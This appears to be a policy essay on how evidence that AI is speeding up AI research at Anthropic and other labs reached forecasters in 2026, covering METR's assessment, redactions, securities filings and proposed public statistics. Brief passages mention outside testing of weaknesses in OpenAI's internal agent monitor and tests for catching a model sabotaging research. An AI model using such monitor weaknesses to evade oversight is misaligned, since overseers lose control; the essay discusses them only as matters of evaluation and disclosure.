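California's dates for its verification organisations are late relative to some forecasts of automated AI research. In August, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of the Automated Coder was November 2027, before California has to publish the criteria for these organisations. Their first annual reports on their methods aren't due until at least 12 months after the state designates them.

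StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes the compulsory audits in Illinois as annual. These audits may not help much sooner, because auditors can't check whether companies have followed their Illinois frameworks until the frameworks are due in 2028.

There may also be too few people to audit developers. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell (2026) argues that the Illinois law depends on a profession that does not exist. Financial auditors have agreed standards and long training in applying them. An AI auditor would have to judge whether a test measured a model's ability to escape control, and researchers still disagree about how to do that. In *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Johnson (2026) found in October that lawmakers who want compulsory audits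 are still learning about the pitfalls.

A good audit would mostly show a regulator whether the company did what it promised in its framework. It could confirm that staff ran the required tests before using a model internally, but omit how much computing the company used to train the model and how much faster its researchers now work. An auditor with that access could also check those figures at little extra cost, but nobody has asked for them.

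## What changed forecasts in 2026: company reports, outside assessors and securities filings

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts in April, August and November 2026, using different evidence each time. In April, it drew mainly on METR's tests of publicly sold models, and Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4. In August, Lifland and colleagues turned to coding uplift and revenue, partly because nobody could say what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, and their forecast dates hardly changed. By far the largest change came on 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had used scores from unreleased Anthropic models, which no AI law had required Anthropic to share.

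### How METR investigated Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyse the data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR calling its access "unprecedented". That access included Anthropic's forecasts of how a future model would perform.

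Anthropic could still refuse individual requests. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models. The investigators could question the people who had produced a score, but they couldn't rerun the test.

METR also learned when each model became available to most Anthropic employees. This let it place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones, which outsiders normally can't do.

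### Twice the old pace, give or take a lot

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is for tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer can grade. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3x or 3x, and some of its team disagreed with the conclusion.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In METR's main analysis, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a set of reworked versions of METR's chart, puts the new trend at about 29 points a year, which implies that the old one was about 15.

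The 95% confidence interval is 1.5x to 2.8x, but it reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x, and Brinsa reports that most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. The estimate falls to 1.4x when METR includes other companies' models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR says this may be because Anthropic understated its earlier scores, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because it tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

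Mowshowitz thinks that someone who saw only the public models could have argued that Anthropic made one big jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise kept its old pace. An earlier system card, for one of Anthropic's Haiku models, had put the acceleration at about 1.7x. Scores for more recent, unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9x and made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump.

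METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. This is METR's own judgement, since Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share, and most of the reasons for it are secret. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

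### What Anthropic kept out of the public version

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, but METR could say when Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. That material included key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods were improving, and details of possible bottlenecks. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

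Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the same grounds. This is a good reason to hide an effective training method but a weaker one to hide a single figure for how fast Anthropic's methods improve each year, although that figure might show rivals how far behind they are.

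Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, had proposed a stricter standard six weeks earlier. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that outside scientists should only have to trust evaluators not to lie. They should see enough of the evidence to reach their own conclusions on hard scientific questions and to tell a good evaluator from an overly friendly one. The benchmark analysis meets that standard fairly well, since readers have already redrawn the chart and argued about it, but they cannot examine the 80% figure in a similar way.

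METR's access also revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report. In the public version of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97x from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

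A forecaster who read only the public version could reasonably have guessed 1.3x. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes METR as finding that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but METR thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

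In May, METR (2026) also concluded that Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. METR still agreed with the claim because of other evidence. Among other errors, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

### From METR's estimate to a forecast of 2027

The November forecasts are for a milestone called the Superhuman AI Researcher. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, gave a 50% chance that a company would reach it before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the authors expect it in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, and they name METR's assessment as the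 biggest single reason.

They estimate from METR's figures that AI alone is speeding up progress by about 1.7x. That is roughly what one gets by attributing 80% of a doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

Attributing 80% of the *extra* speed to AI instead gives 1.8x, so the choice of method hardly matters here. The inputs matter much more. With AI's share still at 80%, METR's range of 1.3x to 3x becomes about 1.2x to 2.4x. If AI is responsible for only half of a doubling, the result is 1.4x.

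In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the project's model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7x or more by November. The forecasters responded with several new estimates:

| Method | When the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
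| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the full model that reach 1.7x in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The project's full model generates many possible futures from different assumptions, and the forecasters get the February date from those that match METR's estimate. If they also require the speed-up to have been 1.2x in May, the date moves later, because AI's contribution grows more slowly in the futures that remain.

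The dates are fairly close together, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the methods rely heavily on data from one company. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and warn of possible modelling errors, though they doubt any would change the main conclusion. They couldn't establish why their August model had been so wrong.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if AI has doubled the pace of progress:

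1. Progress comes from better methods and from more training compute. Compute isn't growing any faster than before, so better methods must account for the whole acceleration. If the two used to contribute equally, methods would now have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of 2x to 3x.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If these matter equally and only labour has sped up, the labour uplift must be the square of the improvement in methods, or 4x to 9x.
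3. Each new improvement is harder to find than the last. After several months at the faster pace, the uplift needed to sustain it may be about 10x.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, which fits Cotra's estimate surprisingly well. But they voted with emoji, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

Anthropic's own earlier estimate fits much less well. In April the company thought that doubling its progress would take an uplift of about 40x, ten times the 4x that staff were then reporting. If that was right, 12x is far too little, and AI must be responsible for less of the acceleration than METR thinks. Otherwise, Anthropic badly underestimated the effect of faster research on progress. Outsiders could test these explanations if they had the redacted figures.

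### Could something other than AI explain the acceleration?

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a simple alternative explanation for the faster improvement in Anthropic's models in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread that now includes comments on METR's assessment. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Nobody credited coding agents for that, because they weren't yet good enough. Anthropic's models didn't speed up by a similar amount until late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic got the same benefit later.

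If OpenAI had already sped up, its faster pace would be part of the baseline, which would help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4x when other companies' models are included. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

METR agrees that factors other than AI mattered a lot in late 2025, but disagrees about why progress is still fast a year later. It may well have good evidence that AI has become the main cause, but that evidence isn't public.

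dprkay prefers a mixture of explanations. The data fit quite well if Anthropic made a large jump with Mythos and afterwards improved 1.63 times as fast as before. Attributing 80% of that increase to AI would put its speed-up at about 1.5x, enough to matter but less of a shock to the August model.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts that benchmarks are a good guide to real research. OpenAI and Google have published data on how long a task their models can complete 80% of the time when used inside the company. Converting benchmark scores into METR's time horizons gives 26.7 hours for the best models of early September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

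A gap that large is a serious problem for forecasts that extend benchmark trends, but less of one for METR's estimate, which was explicitly about well-specified tasks. A model that can manage only 12 minutes of messy work could still speed up research considerably if staff give it hundreds of small jobs a day. Naam uses little Anthropic data because the company has published less of it. Naam also calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that says it will soon double its pace of progress.

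Other readers accept METR's finding but draw a narrower conclusion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner, but has moved only moderately towards expecting an "intelligence explosion", in which progress then keeps accelerating. A doubling of progress without extra computing power rules out the strongest claims that computing power is the bottleneck, but it could still become one later.

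### Anthropic's securities filing

In early November, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Cotra, who quotes the filing, explains that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets this threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research. Anthropic meets it if it observes or expects progress that fast and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already met it.

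No securities rule mentions AI acceleration, but leaving it out of the filing would have been risky. Before a company sells shares to the American public, it must file a document with the Securities and Exchange Commission that describes the investment's main risks and includes what a reasonable investor would consider important. Investors would care about the threshold if crossing it could lead Anthropic to slow down or spend more on safeguards. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares and lose money can sue over an important omission without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Congress later protected many honest predictions from such lawsuits, but not those in a company's first public offering.

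Anthropic's offering could be the largest ever, according to Chan and Huamani. The company therefore has far more to lose from a misleading filing than from SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation.

A forecaster still has to read such a filing carefully. Lawyers include risks that may never materialise because a warning is an easy defence against a lawsuit. But a federal appeals court held in 2021, in a case against Google's parent company Alphabet, that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. A forecaster can therefore infer from the word "imminently" that Anthropic's lawyers probably thought the company was close to the threshold and didn't think it had clearly crossed it.

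Securities law requires regular reports from companies that sell shares to the public, and Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft already file them. A start-up that raises all its money from private investors, as Anthropic did when it raised billions of dollars, generally doesn't have to publish anything like Anthropic's filing. The law can also require less from a larger company, because whether a development is important enough to disclose depends on the whole business. If Google began developing AI models twice as fast, the change might matter much less to Alphabet's shareholders than the same change would to Anthropic's, because Alphabet also has a huge advertising business.

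Securities filings are also poorly timed for forecasters. A company going public can have the regulator review a draft in confidence, and need not publish the filing until 15 days before it starts marketing the shares to investors. Listed companies must announce certain events, such as a bankruptcy or a serious cyberattack, within four business days, but crossing their own AI threshold isn't one of them.

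A warning without numbers may be enough for investors who want to know how faster research could affect profits, but a forecaster needs to know whether the speed-up is 1.4x or 1.8x. Anthropic's filing does contain some numbers. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026) reports the figure in its title and Anthropic's statement that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

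For the second quarter, Anthropic had reported an eightfold increase in output per engineer over 2021–2024, and said even this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. Output per engineer is unlikely to have risen more than fivefold in one quarter, so the company probably used a different measure for the new 45x figure. Kwa's basic calculation takes the square root of the increase in code, so switching from 8x to 45x would raise a researcher's estimated uplift from 2.8x to 6.7x. A forecaster who used the new figure without checking its definition could badly misjudge the trend.

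### Figures that companies chose to publish

Companies also published several voluntary figures about their unreleased models and the role of AI in their research:

| Company | Figure | What the company counted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude led 26% of AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February | Work under human supervision, using ratings by Anthropic's own models |
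| Google DeepMind | No significant speed-up in AI progress | The trend in its internal capability index |
| Google DeepMind | A human had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes | Changes to code |
| OpenAI | Solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems | Results from about 4,000 problems given to an unreleased model |

Subtracting Google's 88% from 100% leaves 12%, but this can't be compared with Anthropic's 26% as a share of work that AI does alone. Claude can "lead" a piece of work while a human supervises it, and Google might count the same work in its 88%. The figures also cover different kinds of work, since research includes a lot besides code. Anthropic's models did the rating at Anthropic, and nobody has used the same method at Google.

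Google DeepMind's October report is still important evidence against a general acceleration. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's capability index had risen steadily even though AI wrote most of its production code. Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend, but DeepMind attributed this to more computing and organisational investment. Anthropic may have pulled ahead in using AI for research. The two companies' indexes might also give different results for the same models. Outsiders could check this if both companies published scores on a common set of benchmarks.

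DeepMind's account changed within weeks. In late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building successor models a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The October report was about measured progress and Kavukcuoglu was speaking in an interview, so both could be true, but neither quantifies the effect.

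OpenAI's mathematics is easier to verify. On 6 October the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, and the next day it withdrew three over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer can check. Anyone can run those checks without access to the model and without trusting OpenAI.

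The model made progress on about 9% of the problems it received, mostly from a single prompt. Forecasters learned that OpenAI had an internal model with extraordinary mathematical ability, months after the Hugging Face breach revealed a different internal model. They still couldn't tell how much the new model sped up OpenAI's researchers, because mathematics has clear problems and checkable answers, while AI researchers often have to decide which problem is worth the computing.

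### How secure is voluntary access?

METR published its assessment seven days after finishing work at Anthropic, much faster than any of the legal channels, but it could do so only because Anthropic was willing to give it access. Forecasters would also have liked to know how Anthropic splits its computing between capabilities and safety, but the company dropped a planned check of this midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion.

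METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member discussed a job with Anthropic during the period and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. None of this suggests that METR softened its findings, and it did say that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration. But an evaluator that depends on companies for access has a reason to temper its criticism, and readers can't easily tell when it has done so.

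The risk to company staff became a public issue on 9 October, when OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reports both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

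The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what information the researchers shared and what OpenAI's rules allowed. A company can have legitimate reasons to control what its staff send to an evaluator. But employees at other companies who read about the case might now check with a lawyer before answering an evaluator's questions. METR's assessment of Anthropic relied on about fifteen conversations in which employees answered such questions.

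On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in three weeks of testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI did not stop METR from publishing, but the findings covered the system as it stood in July, so their publication is little evidence of how freely OpenAI's staff will talk to METR in future.

Some industry leaders support voluntary access. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for placing outside evaluators inside leading companies and suggested METR. OpenAI's Sam Altman also backed the idea. Mowshowitz wants Congress to go further and subpoena the full METR report from Anthropic. A subpoena would not depend on the company's goodwill, but it might lead companies to write down less or refuse to let the next evaluator in.

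### Did any document required by an AI law change the forecasts?

The table traces the main evidence for the November revision back to its source:

| Evidence | How it became public | Did an AI law require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Progress about twice as fast, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI | METR's assessment | No |
| Index scores for unreleased models | METR's assessment, with Anthropic's permission | No |
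| Share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Anthropic's own graph | No |
| Staff estimates of labour uplift | Informal polls and surveys | No |

System cards come closest to being an exception, because they can also serve as SB 53's transparency reports. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's assessment, estimated that progress had sped up by at least 1.5x. The 1.7x figure came from the Haiku card. The law may have required Anthropic to publish something when it released those models, but Anthropic chose to include the speed-up figures.

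Those figures also seem to have changed few minds at the time. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, and the AI Futures Project waited for METR before announcing its large revision. Forecasters may have missed the figures, distrusted a company's estimate of its own progress, or needed METR's judgement about how much of that progress was due to AI. Requiring every company to publish a speed-up figure might have less effect than supporters hope unless someone independent checks it.

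Officials may have received more information than forecasters did. Anthropic's confidential summaries to California, or a Model Report sent to the EU's AI Office, could have described the acceleration months earlier. If they did, that information never reached the forecasters.

SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk could apply to a document like the August risk report. Anthropic publishes these reports under its voluntary policy, but the ban isn't limited to documents the law requires. A case over the phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" would be difficult to win, because Anthropic's central estimate was below 2 and METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. The public learned about the private wording only because Anthropic had shown it to METR.

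## How confidential reports could produce public figures

Starting in 2027, California's SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to write an annual report that combines and anonymizes information from confidential reports of critical AI safety incidents. The office must send it to the Legislature and the governor. The law doesn't expressly require the office to publish it, but reports to the Legislature are normally public.

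The report will cover only incidents that the office has reviewed. The California Legislature also barred the office from including anything that would compromise trade secrets, public safety, national security or a developer's cybersecurity. The report doesn't have to cover internal-use risk summaries, training compute, test scores or coding uplift.

The first edition could be very short. In August an official from the governor's emergency office said that the Hugging Face breach didn't meet the threshold for reporting, so the report may leave out the best-known AI accident of 2026. Anonymity is also hard to preserve with so few companies. If the office reviews only one or two incidents in a year, it will have to either describe them so vaguely that readers learn little or accept that readers will guess which company was involved.

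SB 53 doesn't clearly stop the office from also publishing totals based on the confidential internal-use summaries, such as the number of developers that sent one. A total would reveal very little of what the summaries contain. But the law doesn't require the office to publish totals, and officials who handle confidential documents tend to be cautious. The summaries don't have to include any numbers either, so the office may only be able to count how many it received.

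### The case for confidentiality

Companies often object to publication because of trade secrets. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* describes xAI's lawsuit against AB 2013, a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. xAI argues that the law violates the Fifth Amendment by taking its trade secrets without compensation.

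This argument is stronger for some figures than for others. Chan and colleagues rate the sensitivity of each measure they propose. Benchmark scores get a low rating. Tests of whether a company would catch a model sabotaging its research get a low-to-moderate rating, because a detailed breakdown could show which attacks work. Staff surveys of productivity are not among the measures they single out for confidential reporting to governments, and a company that learns its rival's engineers work twice as fast still doesn't know how they do it.

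Security arguments for keeping reports confidential apply mostly to technical details, such as how a model got around its monitors, and hardly at all to dates or totals.

Confidentiality may make companies more candid. Anthropic's August risk report is some evidence for this, since the company was more forthcoming about the speed-up from AI in the private version than in the public one. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. They would let companies anonymise and combine their reports, so that no company suffers for looking for problems.

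Published figures could also make companies race. Anthropic redacted METR's assessment partly to avoid helping other developers speed up, and even a number published without details could add to the pressure. A company at 1.5x that learns a rival has reached 3x might cut back on safety testing to catch up.

But companies already send each other such signals. Chan and colleagues expect companies with strong benchmark results to publish them for marketing and recruitment, while weak results may go unreported. Rivals therefore see mostly the strong results, and requiring figures from every company might make the leader look less far ahead.

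### The case for publication

Outsiders can catch problems that a small state office would miss. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) quotes the governor's experts as favouring "public-facing transparency requirements to best advance accountability". In September 2026 the Midas Project, which had challenged OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, suggested that the company had broken SB 53 with its Astra models. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and that the group said it hadn't. The group could not have checked this commitment if OpenAI had made it only to the state.

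Arnold and Llerena similarly point out that academics, policy specialists and even employees of OpenAI and its competitors publicly asked useful questions about the Hugging Face breach, and that most of the experts who analysed it work outside government.

To support forecasting, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that trackers like Epoch AI's add standard indicators of AI's part in AI research, such as the share of research engineering tasks that AI agents complete. It also proposes summaries of how companies' results compare with danger thresholds, and calls for research on how to share test results while protecting private information.

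There is also a democratic argument for disclosure. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises a brief in which the institute, a free-speech group, defends AB 2013. The institute argues that large technology companies control access to information about their systems, and that transparency laws help people make informed decisions as citizens as well as consumers. This argument may be stronger for internal models, since anyone can learn something about a public chatbot by using it. Arnold and Llerena call governments' lack of visibility "a problem as much about democratic governance as it is about safety".

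In SB 53's opening findings, California's lawmakers called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" to inform both the government and the public. But under the law, only the government receives the reports on internal use of AI models.

A regulator could keep a 40-page assessment secret and publish four figures from it, because the reasons for secrecy apply mostly to technical detail and a forecaster needs only a few numbers. This compromise would hurt outside scrutiny more than forecasting, because outsiders can't find flaws in a test they can't read about.

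### What the First Amendment allows

A law that makes a company publish information regulates its speech, so the company can challenge the law under the First Amendment. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards that a court might apply:

| Standard | Where it applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate what someone says | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest; few laws survive |
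| Intermediate scrutiny | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* review, from a 1985 Supreme Court case | Commercial speech that is purely factual and uncontroversial | The law reasonably relates to a substantial interest and isn't unduly burdensome; most laws survive |

xAI's lawsuit is an early test for AI. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013 while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes his reasoning that a required disclosure can count as commercial speech if it informs people about "actual or potential" transactions. Buyers can use the information to compare AI models on the market. California's attorney general made the same argument on appeal, calling AB 2013 "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law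 before US appellate court* (2026).

California's win was a cautious one. Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the more lenient *Zauderer* review, and saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win in the end. The Knight Institute wants the appeals court to use a relaxed standard for accurate information about commercial products. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) and 28 scholars and civil society groups also filed a brief supporting the state. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, heard the appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

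Bernal's reasoning doesn't easily apply to internal models. Customers can't buy a model that its developer keeps for itself, so they don't need to compare it with other models.

The Ninth Circuit gave states a better argument on 9 November, when it let California require large companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and from the energy they buy. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court treated these reports as commercial speech because they are factual and matter to investors. The court also rejected the argument that California should have limited the duty to publicly traded companies.

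A state could defend a duty to publish training compute, or the date staff began using a model, in much the same way. Both are facts about a company's own operations, and investors might well want them. The climate challengers argued that California could have produced its own emissions estimates, but that alternative would be even less realistic for a secret model, because Epoch AI can't estimate the training compute of a model it doesn't know exists.

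The same ruling could make it harder to require companies to publish risk assessments. The court found that California probably can't make companies publish reports on their financial risks from climate change. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that such reports require companies to predict an uncertain future and make value judgements on a politically contested subject. An assessment of whether a model could escape human control is also a prediction about a contested danger.

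SB 53's transparency reports include summaries of such assessments, so a company might cite the ruling to challenge them. California could reply that SB 53 lets companies design their own frameworks and summarise assessments they have already made, whereas the climate law prescribed a framework. If a court struck down the summary requirement, most of SB 53 would probably survive, because the law provides for its remaining parts to stay in force.

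A figure for coding uplift is harder to classify as fact or opinion. It is a fact that 200 engineers gave a median answer of 2x, but each answer is an opinion, and the company may disagree. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring the company to report the question and the answers without having to endorse them. Sokhansanj and Arnold similarly advise lawmakers to ask for facts instead of judgements, and to connect each disclosure to a product or how a company develops it.

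Lawmakers should also avoid turning the figure into a warning. Courts have struck down compulsory cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. A law that made a company describe its uplift as a sign of a coming intelligence explosion would invite the same objection.

All this could change, because the climate ruling came from a divided panel and decided only which claims were likely to succeed. Stempel (2026), in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, calls it a partial victory for the US Chamber of Commerce and the other business groups that sued.

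Collecting information in confidence can still raise First Amendment problems. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that online services write reports on risks to children, even though the state would have kept those reports confidential. But a state has a stronger legal position if it collects facts privately and publishes its own statistics, because no company has to make a public statement. Combined figures would also weaken trade-secret objections like xAI's.

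Anonymous statistics might also reduce the pressure to race. In the climate case, the court credited studies finding that compulsory reporting cut emissions by about 7% to 8%. If companies were publicly ranked by coding uplift, they would have the opposite incentive, to raise their scores, because a high score could attract investors and staff.

### Requiring a minimum assessment

An agency can't publish statistics on things that companies never measured. Arnold and Llerena want the law to set minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that companies have no incentive to assess less in order to report less.

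They don't specify what the minimum should be. A minimum useful to forecasters could cover the most capable model that staff used during the quarter. The developer would report the model's date of first use, its training compute, its scores on a fixed set of benchmarks and the results of a standard staff survey. This wouldn't take much extra work. Chan and colleagues consider benchmark results highly feasible to report, and count staff surveys among the most straightforward ways to compare progress in automating different kinds of research.

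The law would have to define the tests precisely, because scores can depend on the software around a model and how the evaluators set up the task. The tests would also need to be replaced regularly. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored too high on all of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations for them to measure further improvement.

A company might also treat the minimum as all it needs to do. That would weaken testing at companies that now do more than the minimum, although they would still have their own reasons to find out whether a model is dangerous. At a company that tests very little, even a modest minimum would be an improvement.

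### Five developers and one public figure

Suppose five developers report coding uplifts of 1.3x, 1.4x, 1.5x, 1.6x and 3.0x to a state agency, and all five measured them in the same way. The agency wants to publish something useful without revealing any company's figure. The table applies the AI Futures Project's simple formula to each option, with a doubling time of five months and a milestone of 20x:

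| What the agency publishes | Result | Months to the Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.5x | 26 |
| Mean | 1.76x | 23 |
| Maximum | 3.0x | 16 |
| Number of developers in each range | Two below 1.5x, two from 1.5x to 2x, one from 2x to 4x | 13 to 21 for the leader |
| An auditor's statement | At least one developer has reached 3x and none has reached 5x | 11 to 16 for the leader |

The first company to reach the milestone sets its date, so a forecaster needs the leading company's figure. Using the mean gives a date seven months too late. The mean also doesn't represent any of the five companies, since four are below it and one is far above it.

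The error grows if the forecaster also uses the mean to measure growth. Suppose that three months later the leader has reached 4.0x and the others haven't moved. AI's contribution at the leader has risen from 2 to 3, which implies a doubling time of 5.1 months and leaves about 14 months until the Automated Coder. The mean has risen only from 1.76x to 1.96x, which implies a doubling time of 8.9 months and leaves 38 months. The forecaster would therefore expect the Automated Coder two years too late.

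Publishing the maximum fixes this but may reveal which company reported it. Anthropic has said so much about its own uplift that many readers would assume any high figure was Anthropic's. If they were right, the agency would have revealed a confidential number. Otherwise, they would misjudge both Anthropic and the company that reported the figure.

Even the mean isn't completely anonymous. The leader knows its own figure, so it can work out that the other four average 1.45x and that it is far ahead. If only two developers reported, each could calculate the other's uplift exactly. An agency would therefore need a minimum number of reports before publishing an average.

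**Publishing how many developers fall in each range** is probably the best compromise. Forecasters would know that at least one developer was between 2x and 4x, and rivals wouldn't learn the exact figure even if they guessed which company it was. California's AB 2013 already lets developers report the size of their training data as a range. The agency would have to set the top range well above current values, or all the leading developers would soon be in it.

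**Delaying publication** would protect a company's immediate plans but give the public less warning. If the agency published the 3.0x figure six months late, only 10 of the 16 months would remain. A three-month delay would leave 13. The agency should also publish the date of the survey, because a forecaster who mistook the six-month-old figure for a current one would predict the milestone six months too late.

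**An auditor's statement** would rest on a figure that someone outside the company had checked. Readers could calculate a growth rate from a series of statements, though not from one. With thresholds at 2x, 3x, 5x, 9x and 17x, AI's contribution (the amount above 1x) doubles from each threshold to the next. If the same company stayed in the lead, the time between two consecutive statements would be the doubling time.

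Auditors would first have to agree on how to measure uplift. That may be hard, since Anthropic and Cotra disagreed in November over whether the company had already met its own threshold for accelerated progress.

Fixed reporting dates would improve all of these designs. SB 53 lets each developer propose its own schedule, which makes the reports hard to combine. With a five-month doubling time, AI's contribution grows by about half in three months. A company that measured 3.0x in January would measure about 4.0x in April, so two equally advanced companies reporting three months apart would give quite different figures.

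Fixed reporting dates can also protect secrets, because if every developer reports each quarter whether or not it has a new model, nobody can infer a coming launch from a report's arrival. Arnold and Llerena add an argument from METR and other evaluators that periodic reports reduce the pressure to rush an assessment just before a release.

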